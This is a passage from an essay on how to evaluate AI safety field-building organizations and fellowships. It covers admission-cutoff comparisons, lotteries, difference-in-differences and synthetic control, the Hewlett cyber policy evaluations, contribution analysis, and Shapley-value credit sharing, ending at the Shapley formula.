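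Programmes could reach a large enough sample sooner by pooling their data and aligning their rankings at the cutoffs, as Non and colleagues did. Ranks are also safer to combine than raw scores, since one panel may give a 7 to an applicant another would give a 5. But a pooled average can hide large differences between programmes. In the 14-programme study, narrow winners at Luxembourg's national research fund won later grants far more often than near-misses (46% versus 14%), while those at Canada's health research agency won them less often (38% versus 50%). Programmes would also need to match applicants across their records, because someone who narrowly missed one fellowship may have received another.

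### Objections from people who run programmes

In the debate that followed the audit, the MATS staff member argued that the programme can't experiment with admissions because mentors choose the fellows. The mentors are unpaid volunteers, and the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. A wasted cohort would also be a serious loss if very powerful AI is a few years away. These are good reasons not to impose random admissions on mentors, but they don't apply to a study of past decisions, which wouldn't change whom mentors choose.

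MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and senior hires, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. A commenter with experience in global health thought 3 to 5 years of follow-up might be necessary. This also favors using old cohorts, because the people MATS accepted or rejected in 2023 have already had that time.

Someone who has worked with ML4Good raised two further problems. One was that some programmes accept everyone who meets an absolute standard, whether that is 15 of 100 applicants or 25. Cutoffs in these programmes are not arbitrary, although the auditor had described cutoffs as relatively arbitrary. But the design only requires applicants just above and below the cutoff to be similar, and the same person expected the 15th and 16th candidates to differ little.

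The more serious problem is that a comparison at the cutoff never includes the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined and are the main reason the programme exists. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference at the margin. It may be more likely to change a marginal applicant's career, but changing an outstanding applicant's career is worth more. Suppose a fellowship has a 20% chance of making the difference for a marginal applicant, whose work is worth 1 unit, and a 2% chance for an outstanding one, whose work is worth 50. The expected gain is 0.2 units for the marginal applicant and 1 unit for the outstanding one. An estimate at the cutoff can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it can't settle whether the programme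 should exist.

### Admission by lottery

Choosing all participants by lottery would remove the need to fit lines, but it would turn away some of the best candidates. A partial lottery avoids this. The Research on Research Institute suggested that funders put near-misses and narrow winners into a random draw, according to Times Higher Education.

A programme with 126 places could give the top 90 applicants a place and draw lots for the other 36 places among the next 72. Each round would add 36 people who won the draw and 36 who lost it, so three rounds would provide the 95 per group that a plain comparison needs. With three fellowships a year, MATS could collect the sample in about a year and then wait for the outcomes. A discontinuity design would need several times as many applicants.

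Some commenters still thought it unfair for a good applicant to lose a place by chance. Others replied that when a ranking is mostly noise, chance already decides who gets in, and announcing a lottery at least makes this public. They suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified for the draw, which would preserve some of the benefit of being selected. The certificate would also make the measured effect smaller, since part of a fellowship's benefit is the credential. Mentors would have to agree to the lottery too, and might do so only when they were unsure which of two applicants to choose.

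### Effects on applicants and effects on the field

Even a perfect study of this kind measures how a programme affects the people it accepts relative to those it rejects, which can differ greatly from its effect on the field. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for 100 junior jobs. Without the programme, each group would get 50 jobs. With it, the fellows get 60 and the near-misses 40. The study would correctly find a 20-point gap, but the field would have 100 people either way. The €180,000 advantage in the Dutch study may partly reflect such competition, because later grants also came from limited budgets, and one applicant's success could mean another's rejection.

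Spillover can also hide growth. If a fellow founds an organization that creates ten new jobs and fills them with near-misses, the near-misses' rate rises from 40% to 50%. The gap falls to 10 points even though the field has gained ten researchers. Rejected applicants may also learn from applying. Non and colleagues cite research in which entering a grant competition increased people's publications whether or not they won.

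The method also works only for organizations that choose among applicants. It could measure how MATS affects its fellows, but not whether METR changed a company's safety policy or whether a Timaeus paper led a mathematician who had never applied to any program to enter the field.

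## Comparing an organization's topic with similar topics

An evaluator can estimate an organization's effect on people who never applied to it by comparing topics instead of applicants. If research on scheming sped up more after Apollo opened than research on similar topics with no dedicated organization did, the difference may be Apollo's effect.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as arguably the most popular research design for estimating effects without a randomized experiment. With Y for the number of papers a year:

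effect = (Y of the topic after founding − Y before) − (Y of the comparison after founding − Y before)

Growth in the comparison topics is used to estimate the background trend. This requires the parallel-trends assumption that, without the organization, its topic would have changed by the same amount as the comparison topics did. The topics can differ in size. For example, one can have 20 more papers a year than another, as long as the gap would have stayed at 20 without the organization.

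An evaluator can check whether the gap between the topics was constant before the founding. If it was already widening, the assumption is implausible. Nobody can check the assumption for later years, because that would require knowing what would have happened without the organization. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) sets out a weaker assumption, which allows the gap to widen at a steady rate and counts only a change in that rate as an effect. For example, if a topic was pulling ahead by three papers a year before the founding and by five a year afterwards, the organization would get credit for two a year. This version needs several years of data from before the founding to show that the rate was steady.

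### Added papers or growth rates

The answer can depend on whether the evaluator counts added papers or compares growth rates. In this invented example, the organization appears to have helped on one scale but not on the other.

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Added papers | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization's topic | 10 | 60 | 50 | 6 |
| Comparison topics together | 40 | 200 | 160 | 5 |

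Annual output rose by 50 papers in the organization's topic and by 160 in the comparison topic, so the effect measured in added papers is 50 − 160, or −110 a year. The organization's topic grew sixfold and the comparison topic fivefold, so the effect measured in growth rates is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, a gain of 20%. The first calculation implies that without the organization, its topic would have grown from 10 papers a year to 170. The second implies that it would have grown to 50 instead of the actual 60, so the organization added 10.

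The figure of −110 also depends on pooling the comparison topics. If the 40 comparison papers came from four topics with 10 each, the average comparison topic grew from 10 papers to 50. The effect in added papers is then 50 − 40, or +10, which agrees with the growth rates. *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024) gives the general rule that comparing added amounts can be badly wrong, and can even reverse the sign of an effect, when the groups start at different sizes and would have grown in proportion to their size. Choosing comparison topics of about the same initial size makes the results in added papers and growth rates agree more closely.

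Comparing the number of papers each topic added makes sense if growth doesn't depend on a topic's size, as when a funder pays for five new projects on every topic. Growth rates are the better comparison if larger topics gain more papers because they have more researchers to train students and more results to build on, which is probably closer to how most research topics grow. An evaluator can check whether the topics gained similar numbers of papers or grew by similar percentages in the years before the organization was founded. An evaluator who uses growth rates can still report the effect as a number of papers, such as 10, which is more useful to a funder than a ratio.

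Growth rates can exaggerate a new topic's progress because it starts with few papers. A topic that goes from one paper to three has tripled, and few established topics triple in a year. Comparison topics should therefore be similar in age as well as size.

An evaluator usually has to choose a scale for measuring outcomes. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if treatment was assigned at random or as if at random, if the distribution of outcomes without treatment would have stayed the same over time, or if the population is a mixture of these two cases. Founders do not pick topics at random, and AI safety research has changed over time, so an evaluator has to argue for one scale and should do so before seeing the results.

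### Cell lines that moved for unrelated reasons

*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) used this method to measure how much an institution helps others build on research. It studied biological resource centres, which store cell lines, microorganisms and DNA, check that samples are correctly labelled, and supply them to any scientist. A paper whose materials are in such a centre might attract many citations because the centre made the work easier to use, or because the centre took in materials from important papers. Similarly, a safety organization's topic could grow because of the organization's work, or because the topic was already promising.

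Furman and Stern found three collections that had moved to the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection, for reasons unrelated to how much scientists were using the materials. The Salk Institute gave up its Tumor Immunology Bank under funding pressure, and Sloan-Kettering gave up its Human Tumor Bank because of an institution-wide budget problem. Both transfers began in the early 1980s. The third collection moved in 1994, when the researcher who kept it, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute for a university in Texas. Scientists could already get the materials from the previous holders, so the transfers changed how easily and reliably they could do so.

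The three collections were linked to 108 articles, each describing a material. Furman and Stern paired each article with another from the same journal and year, using a National Library of Medicine algorithm that ranks articles by the terms they share. If no article was similar enough, they used the one printed just before the original. They then counted citations to all 216 articles up to 2001. Because news of a transfer could spread early and some materials took two years to become available, Furman and Stern treated the year of the transfer and the years just before and after it as a separate period.

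Their first model separated selection from the centre's own contribution:

log(expected citations) = pair + year + age + S × (material ever moved) + D × (after the move)

The first three terms allow for differences between pairs of articles, calendar years and ages of articles. S applies to the moved articles in every year, including those before the transfer, so it measures how much more important they were to begin with. D applies only afterwards. The estimates imply that the moved articles attracted 2.12 times as many citations as their partners even without the transfer, and that the transfer multiplied this by a further 1.71:

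2.12 × 1.71 ≈ 3.6

Comparing the articles only after the transfer would have attributed a 260% increase to the centre, while the model's estimate is 71%. The two groups still differed, because the collections contained unusually important materials, but the reasons for the transfers made it less likely that something else changed for the moved articles at the same time.

The estimated increase in citations varies with the model. It is 125% when each article has its own baseline, and 68% when the moved articles may also follow a different trend as they age. Without the control articles, it is 58% or 63%. Furman and Stern give a range of 57% to 135% across their models. The centre clearly seems to have helped, but the size of the increase depends on assumptions about how citations would otherwise have changed as the articles aged.

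Citations showed no clear upward trend in the nine years before the materials moved, apart from a small and noisy rise two to three years before the transfer period. Afterwards, the gain in citations grew from about 40% in the first years to more than 125% after ten. An evaluation that stopped in 2026 could therefore miss much of the eventual effect of an organization founded in 2023.

Citations to the moved articles might also have displaced citations to similar ones. Furman and Stern found that citations to the most closely related other article by the same authors rose by about 75%. This makes it unlikely that scientists were just switching between one team's papers, but they could still have switched from materials developed by rival teams. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%, which is better evidence of wider use.

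The centre also seemed to generate citations for less money than new research did. Storing a material cost at most about $10,000, or between $244 and $1,033 for each extra citation, depending on how often scientists would have cited the article anyway. New research cost about $2,887 per citation. Furman and Stern call this comparison speculative, and it counts every citation as equally valuable.

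### When a leading scientist dies

A topic-level study also has to identify who is doing the extra work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) did this for the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their deaths changed who led a subfield, mostly for reasons unrelated to how the subfield was developing.

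For every article on which a scientist had been the last author (usually the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death, the study used the same National Library of Medicine algorithm to find similar articles by anyone. Each set of similar articles was treated as a subfield. This produced 3,076 affected subfields, most of which overlapped very little. The study compared them with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around articles by eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. At the time of the death, the affected subfields averaged 76 articles and the comparison subfields 77, although they had not been matched on size.

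Azoulay and colleagues then split the later papers by whether any author they could identify had ever coauthored a paper with the scientist. This is similar to separating a founding community from everyone else.

| Papers by | Change after the death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| The scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| All authors | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

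A study of total output would have found little change. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so a modest rise in output among the others outweighed even a large fall in theirs. Most of the rise came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and it was greatest among influential papers. The number of papers that would rank among the most cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase.

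Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader. The rise was about 13% in the subfields of scientists in the upper half by citation count and about 4% in the rest. Few of the 452 scientists could have blocked newcomers directly, since only three had served on the main American grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals.

A well-known safety organization could deter outsiders in the same way, and counting only the output of the organization and its collaborators would hide the loss. But a scientist's death is a poor model for an organization's founding, because the subfields studied were already established. Azoulay and colleagues note that strong leadership may help a new subfield by giving researchers shared assumptions and methods. A new organization may attract people to a problem for several years before its reputation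 deters anyone.

A subfield can also grow without science as a whole growing. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A safety organization's topic could likewise grow at the expense of other safety problems.

### Methods for a single organization

Furman and Stern had 108 articles and Azoulay and colleagues had thousands of subfields, but an evaluator of Apollo has only one organization. Researchers often use two other methods when only one place or group received the treatment.

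Synthetic control builds a comparison out of several topics:

1. Collect topics that have no dedicated organization.
2. Give each a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted average follows the organization's topic as closely as possible before the founding.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average for later years.
4. Subtract that average from the organization's topic to estimate the effect.
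5. Repeat the procedure for each comparison topic as if it had received the organization, and see whether the real gap is unusually large.

A close match can easily happen by luck over three years but is unlikely to over ten or fifteen. In the next table, an organization opens in 2023, and the figures are papers per year.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization's topic | 10 | 14 | 20 | 60 |
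| Topic A | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| Topic B | 16 | 20 | 24 | 60 |
| Half A and half B | 10 | 14 | 20 | 50 |
| Topic C | 10 | 14 | 20 | 70 |

The average of A and B matches the earlier years perfectly and gives an effect of +10, but topic C matches them just as well and gives −10. The data provide no reason to prefer either estimate. The last step is also weak when there are few topics. With 16 comparison topics, the real gap can at best be the largest of 17, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold.

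An interrupted time series uses no comparison topics at all:

1. Record the outcome at regular intervals before the founding.
2. Fit a trend to those figures.
3. Extend the trend past the founding.
4. Measure how far the later figures depart from it, separating a sudden jump from a change in slope.

Without a comparison, the method attributes to the organization the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. With only a few years of earlier data, the shape of the trend is also uncertain. For example, safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022. A straight line through those four years predicts 1.7% for 2026, while a constant growth rate predicts 3.4%. The actual share was 8.3%, so the estimated effect of whatever happened around 2023 is between five and seven percentage points, depending on the trend assumed. The method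 could attribute all of that effect to METR, Apollo, Timaeus or ChatGPT.

Furman and Stern use a similar idea in their estimates without control articles. Their articles were of different ages when the materials moved, so the researchers could estimate how citations normally change with age and separate that from the effect of the transfer, an advantage that a study of a single organization lacks.

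### Does any of this carry over to AI safety?

The biggest obstacle is that founders choose a topic because of what they expect to happen to it. A budget problem at Sloan-Kettering, by contrast, was unrelated to how often anyone cited a particular cell line. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) points out that the parallel-trends assumption is partly an assumption about how the treated group came to be treated. According to *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022), the assumption is likely to fail when people base their decisions on past outcomes, as founders would if they had noticed a topic starting to grow.

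Even if an organization's topic and a similar topic had parallel trends before the founding, they might have diverged afterward without the organization. Suppose founders see from unpublished experiments that language models will soon be capable enough to study deception. They open an organization, and a year later dozens of other teams reach the same conclusion on their own and start work. The organization would seem to have caused the growth. The comparison can also understate the organization's effect. Dedicated organizations look for neglected problems, and some problems are neglected because they are hard to study, so without the organization such a topic might have fallen behind similar ones.

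Sudden losses of funding might come closer to the transfers that Furman and Stern studied. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety groups lost grants promised by a foundation linked to it, for reasons unrelated to the merits of their topics. Comparing the affected topics before and after the collapse would be useless because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, but an evaluator could compare them with topics whose groups had other donors.

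Shared people and funders cause spillover between topics. Azoulay and colleagues removed any comparison subfield that was linked to an affected one, and they could spare these because they had tens of thousands. The conference data cover only 17 safety topics, and the closest comparisons for scheming, such as monitoring and control, are also the most likely to use Apollo's methods or compete for the same researchers. Topics outside safety have less spillover but are less likely to have grown in the same way. Using one nearby group and one distant group would at least show how much the answer depends on the choice of comparison group.

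A topic can seem to grow because researchers renamed it. They used to discuss much of what they now call scheming under the name "deceptive alignment", so a search for "scheming" would make the topic look almost new. Classifying papers by content with a language model helps if the model recognizes older work that uses different vocabulary. Defining a topic by its similarity to the organization's own papers would not help, because later writers may have copied the organization's terms. Azoulay and colleagues avoided a similar problem by building their subfields around articles published before the scientist's death. An evaluator of Apollo could likewise start from papers about deception written before 2023.

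ChatGPT affected every topic at once but, judging by the conference data, it affected some more than others. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, while scheming, monitoring and tests of dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Difference-in-differences removes a shared shock only if the shock would have changed both groups by the same amount on the chosen scale. If ChatGPT tripled research on topics that need a capable language model and increased other research by half, the growth ratio would be 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, and an organization in the first group that had done nothing would appear to have doubled its topic. Comparison topics should therefore depend on language models about as much as the organization's topic does.

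### A study that someone could do now

Nobody appears to have published a difference-in-differences, synthetic control or interrupted time series study of a dedicated AI safety organization's topic. The public dataset of conference papers makes such a study feasible.

The existing topics are too broad for organizations such as Timaeus, so the evaluator would choose a few papers published on the organization's problem before it opened and find every paper with similar content. For comparison topics, the evaluator would start from papers at the same conferences in the same years, on problems that also depend on language models but had no dedicated organization. Someone who does not know the later counts should draw the topics' boundaries.

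The starting date is when the organization first worked publicly on the problem, which may be before its legal founding. Papers take time to write and publish, so a transition period like Furman and Stern's makes sense. For an organization that started in 2023, the evaluator could compare 2019–2022 with 2025–2026 and leave out 2023 and 2024.

**Outcome.** The main outcome would be the number of papers a year with no author from the founding community. A model suited to counts, with T for the organization's topic after founding, is:

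expected papers = exp(topic + year + β × T)

The topic term accounts for differences in size between topics, and the year term removes growth that all the topics share, including growth of the conferences themselves. The effect is exp(β) − 1, so β = 0.18 means a gain of about 20%. The evaluator could use outside citations as a second outcome. To detect displacement, the evaluator would also follow the newcomers' papers on other safety topics, as Azoulay and colleagues did in the life sciences.

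One placebo test is to pretend that the organization opened in 2021 and use only papers up to 2022. An apparent effect would mean that the topic was already growing faster than the comparison topics. Another is to pretend, for each comparison topic in turn, that the organization worked on it. If several of them show gains as large as the real topic's, the result could easily be chance.

The main difficulty would be the small number of papers. Even if papers arrive independently of one another, the uncertainty in the logarithm of a growth ratio depends on all four counts. For the invented topics that grew from 10 papers to 60 and from 40 to 200, the standard error is:

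√(1/10 + 1/60 + 1/40 + 1/200) ≈ 0.38

The 95% range around the 20% gain runs from a loss of about 43% to a gain of about 150%. Estimates for real topics would often be at least as uncertain, because the dataset averages only about seven safety papers per topic for 2019 to 2022 combined. A topic with seven papers before the founding would have to grow more than twice as fast as its comparisons for the difference to be statistically significant, however many papers came later. If a topic had no papers before the founding, its growth ratio would be undefined.

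An evaluator could get more papers by adding preprints, as the people who built the dataset suggest, or by combining organizations. With twenty topics of seven earlier papers each, the evaluator could detect an average gain of roughly 20%, or a somewhat larger one after allowing for differences between topics. The organizations would have opened in different years, a complication that Baker and colleagues cover in their guide. Each topic needs to be compared with topics that have no dedicated organization yet, because a topic whose organization opened two years earlier may still be growing as a result. The result would be an average across dedicated organizations, so a funder could not use it to judge whether Apollo in particular had made a difference.

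The evaluator should report how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) surveys methods for such sensitivity analysis. Suppose the study finds a 20% gain over three years, but the organization's topic would have grown 5% a year faster than the others even without the organization. That alone would produce a gain of 1.05³ − 1, or about 16%, leaving less than 4% attributable to the organization.

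## Retrospective evaluations and how credit is divided

A comparison of topics needs data from before an organization opened and plenty of papers from afterwards. Without those, an evaluator can wait until a field-building effort has ended, then use documents and interviews to judge what it changed. Among fields close to AI safety, cyber policy, which includes encryption, surveillance, privacy and internet governance, has the fullest evaluation of this kind. In April 2014 the Hewlett Foundation, a large American philanthropy, announced it would spend $20 million over five years to build expertise in the subject. Its Cyber Initiative lasted ten years and cost $163.6 million, of which $157 million went to 344 grants and the rest to contracts.

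### Ten years of grants for cyber policy

Hewlett wanted to fill three gaps. Governments and companies were spending heavily on cybersecurity without long-term plans, few people understood both the technology and the policy, and those few had no community of their own. The foundation paid for university programmes, think tanks and training for journalists. It let grantees choose their own issues, whereas Apollo Research promotes one problem, scheming. Hewlett's first large grants were $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

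In 2022 Hewlett hired a consulting firm, Informing Change, to judge the results. The firm's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) drew on internal memos, earlier evaluations, survey data collected by another consultancy, and interviews with foundation staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. It found that enrolment had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, that other universities had started cyber programmes, and that Hewlett's money had helped create new think tanks. Interviewees disagreed about whether policymakers and the public understood the subject any better. Employers still had little demand for graduates in cyber policy. The university programmes looked likely to last, but it was unclear whether the think tanks would find enough money after Hewlett left.

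Informing Change concluded that the evidence strongly supported most grantees' view that Hewlett had significant effects. None of the methods it lists compares cyber policy with a field Hewlett did not fund, so the conclusion rests mainly on what people said and how much the cyber policy field had grown.

In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation calls the initiative "indispensable" to building the field but admits that this is hard to prove. It asks whether its grants generated a wave of interest or rode one that outside events had started, and answers, "we did both". That is probably true, but it barely narrows down the size of the effect. If the number of cyber policy experts had risen from 100 to 500, "both" would be accurate whether Hewlett accounted for 20 of the extra 400 or for 380.

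*Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity* (2014) reports that the foundation more than tripled its original pledge, to $65 million, after cybersecurity had begun to attract much more attention that spring and summer. The timing suggests that most of the money followed a rise in interest that Hewlett had not paid for, so a comparison of 2014 with 2023 would credit the foundation with growth that was already under way.

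### What grantees can tell an evaluator

Grantees know their own plans well. One told Informing Change that its organization would not have started in the field without Hewlett. But that grantee cannot know whether another organization would have done similar work, or how large the field would be today without Hewlett. One field expert considered the field's growth inevitable and credited Hewlett with making the response to it faster and more inclusive, which describes acceleration and fits poorly with the word "indispensable".

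Some interviewees also thought Hewlett's large early grants might have done harm by making other funders feel unneeded. If so, part of Hewlett's money replaced money that others would have given, and the initiative contributed to the think tanks' uncertain future.

By 2023 Hewlett was leaving cyber policy, so grantees had less to gain from flattering it than most people who answer a funder's questions. The choice of interviewees is a bigger concern. A university that set up a cyber programme without Hewlett's help would be an excellent witness to the background trend, yet the firm's list of interviewees names only people who worked for Hewlett, received its money or funded the same field. (It also quotes "field experts" without stating their ties to the foundation.)

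An earlier evaluation had cast its net wider. For the Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), the consultancy Camber Collective held confidential interviews with more than 30 people, about half of whom were not grantees. More than half of the interviewees, including many academics, doubted that universities were the right place for most of the money. The three $15 million grants then made up about 70% of what the initiative had approved. Every former policymaker Camber interviewed had deep reservations about the usefulness of academic writing on cyber issues. Interviewees thought more highly of a much smaller grant to Harvard's Berkman Center, which had brought together security experts, advocates and intelligence officials and produced a widely noticed report, "Don't Panic". (Camber puts that grant at $380,000 in one place and about $500,000 in another.)

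The two evaluations can both be right. Universities take years to train people, and Camber warned that it was too early to judge them. Camber also asked mainly about influence on policy, whereas Informing Change judged the universities largely as a source of trained graduates. Still, Informing Change would probably have heard more doubts if half its interviewees had never received a grant. People without grants have biases too, and Camber attributed some of the complaints to jealousy.

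Records could settle some of this without relying on opinion. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that Hewlett also funded, used federal data on completed degrees to examine whether the 365 institutions in a government programme that certifies cyber courses produce cyber graduates at a higher rate than other institutions. Institutions must meet federal standards to join the programme, so selection would explain part of any gap. A similar study of Hewlett's universities would have the same weakness, but it would show whether their enrolment had grown faster than enrolment elsewhere.

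### Contribution analysis

Evaluators who have mostly documents and interviews often turn to contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed from 1999 onwards. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 guide for people who evaluate agricultural research, Mayne described six steps:

1. State the question about cause and effect, decide how much confidence the answer needs, and check that an effort of this size could plausibly have made an important difference.
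2. Write out the theory of change, which is the chain of events that should lead from the effort to its results. Note the assumption behind each link and what could break it.
3. Gather existing evidence on each link, and on other causes that might explain the results.
4. Assemble the causal story and look for its weakest links.
5. Collect new evidence about those links.
6. Revise the story, and go back to step 4 if it is still weak.

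Hewlett's university grants are a convenient example, although Informing Change did not present its evaluation of them this way. The evidence in the table comes from that evaluation, but the rival causes are only suggestions.

| Link in the chain | Evidence by 2023 | Possible rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grants lead universities to start or expand cyber programmes | Fairly strong: enrolment rose, and interviewees gave Hewlett part of the credit | Student demand after well-publicized attacks |
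| The programmes produce people who understand technology and policy | Fairly strong: more graduates each year | Programmes that universities started without Hewlett |
| Graduates get jobs in cyber policy | Weak: few employers were looking for them | Hiring by governments and companies |
| Their advice improves policy | Weak: much of the advice is informal or confidential | Lobbying and political pressure |

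An evaluator at step 5 would spend the remaining budget on the third link, perhaps by tracing the graduates' careers, because extra interviews about the first link would add little.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes a full application of the method to two research centres that hoped to improve forest management in the Congo Basin. The evaluators identified five routes by which research might have affected logging, then held 65 interviews, read 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They found that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and through the criteria that timber companies must meet for certification. Evaluators of METR could examine its influence on developers' safety policies in much the same way, using process tracing to test each link.

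BetterEvaluation recommends contribution analysis for asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference. It advises against using the method to find out how large the difference was, which the method does not estimate. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of the method's development, explains that Mayne came to see a programme as one part of a "causal package". The package is enough to produce the result and would fail without the programme, but a different package could have produced the same result.

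Suppose a fellowship, a mentor and a grant together bring a physicist into AI safety. If that route would have failed without the fellowship, the fellowship contributed. But if the physicist would otherwise have taken a government job and begun the same research a month later, the fellowship only made the research start a month earlier. The search for rival causes in step 3 can easily miss this because it looks for other things that influenced the physicist, and the government job, which the physicist never took, wasn't one of them.

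Nielsen and Lemire note that funders still ask "how much" a program contributed, and Mayne and others have tried scoring the importance of each cause. But in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors* (2019), Mayne doubted that the question has a quantitative answer. Contribution analysis is also laborious, and two experienced users warned that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions at a time. Practice now varies so much that the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* describes uncertainty about what the method involves and how to judge its quality.

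Mayne (2019) argued in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* that a credible claim about a programme's contribution depends on whether each link in the causal chain held, and that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central. By that standard, an interview in which a professor explains how a Hewlett grant paid for three new posts is stronger evidence than one in which the professor calls Hewlett transformative.

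### Lessons from older fields

Funders often look to history for a theory of change. In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding how to support research on the risks of advanced AI, and its researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked at how earlier fields had grown. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), he chose fields based on their resemblance to AI risk research at the time and the quality of the available sources. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly, and he warned that his impressions of the others were more likely to be wrong.

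His main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. However, fields differed greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

Bioethics benefited from both funding and an opening for outside ethicists. Funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, including the initial money for its two leading institutes. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did. But heart transplants and research scandals had also created a demand for ethical advice, which the American Medical Association had largely declined to supply. European doctors faced the same new technologies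 but kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier. This contrast suggests that the opening mattered a great deal, though it doesn't show how American bioethics would have fared without the funding. Muehlhauser's impression was that the field would have grown much more slowly without it.

Two of the fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, stayed small. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and only about 250 people had been preserved since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Eric Drexler founded the field, but the US government largely excluded him when it wrote its National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in 2003.

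Advocates of both fields sought public attention before they did much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of established scientists in neighboring fields. Many cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention and tried to keep the newcomers out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The advocates may have alienated the people best placed to help them. Muehlhauser was very uncertain about this explanation, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

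His own successful cases give further reason for doubt. Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, became part of mainstream legal scholarship within a few decades. One of its leading figures recalled that colleagues would spend six weeks on family law and then publish articles explaining that everyone in it was "100 percent wrong". Friedrich Hayek, a founder of the neoliberal movement, reached a mass audience through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, two years before he created the society that developed the movement's ideas. So a field can grow despite rudeness to established experts or early publicity, though both may do more damage when the field has few results to show.

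### Studying mostly the fields that succeeded

Comparisons like these require a sample that includes failures. Suppose funders tried to build 100 fields and paid for fellowships in 90 of them.

| | With fellowships | Without fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that grew | 18 | 2 |
| Fields that failed | 72 | 8 |
| Share that grew | 20% | 20% |

Funders used fellowships in 18 of the 20 fields that grew, but they used them just as often in the fields that failed, so fellowships do not explain why some fields grew and others failed. Someone who studied only the fields that grew would miss this and might conclude that fellowships build fields.

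Muehlhauser's sources probably made this bias hard to avoid. He drew on a spreadsheet linked from "Philanthropy's Success Stories" and a large collection of case studies from American philanthropy, then favoured cases with good published histories. A field that disappeared after a few workshops is unlikely to have a good published history. The cryonics and nanotechnology cases help, but they are famous failures with devoted followers who kept records, and they may have little in common with fields that failed with little notice.

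The remedy is to choose the sample before looking at the outcomes. A historian could list every new field that several large foundations named in their annual reports between, say, 1970 and 1990, record what each foundation tried, and only then find out which fields lasted. The conservative legal movement allows a similar but smaller comparison. Its first public interest law firms, which donors had organized by region, did poorly. After a critical report in 1980, donors moved their money to groups that focused on particular issues and on universities, and these did much better. The movement and many of the donors stayed the same, so the change of strategy is a more plausible cause here than in a comparison of bioethics with cryonics. However, American politics had also moved to the right, which may also have helped the later groups.

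### Why claims of credit add up to more than the whole

Even if an evaluator knew exactly what would have happened without each participant, the participants' separate effects might not add up to the total. One of Hewlett's grantees said that whatever it had achieved "was all because of Hewlett". The achievement also depended on the grantee, so each could claim all of it.

Suppose a funder and an organization together produce 10 researchers. If both are needed, removing either one leaves none, so each has an effect of 10 and their claims add up to 20. If either alone would have produced the same 10, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0 and their claims add up to 0, even though they produced 10 researchers.

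| | Researchers | Counterfactual effect of each | Sum of the effects | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Either enough | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit for a result into shares that always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average amount by which the result rises when that participant joins, taken over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. If a result of 10 needs two participants, whoever joins first adds 0 and whoever joins second adds 10, so each averages 5. If either participant alone is enough, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds 0, so each still averages 5.

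For n participants, let v(S) be what a group S would achieve without the others. The share of participant i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

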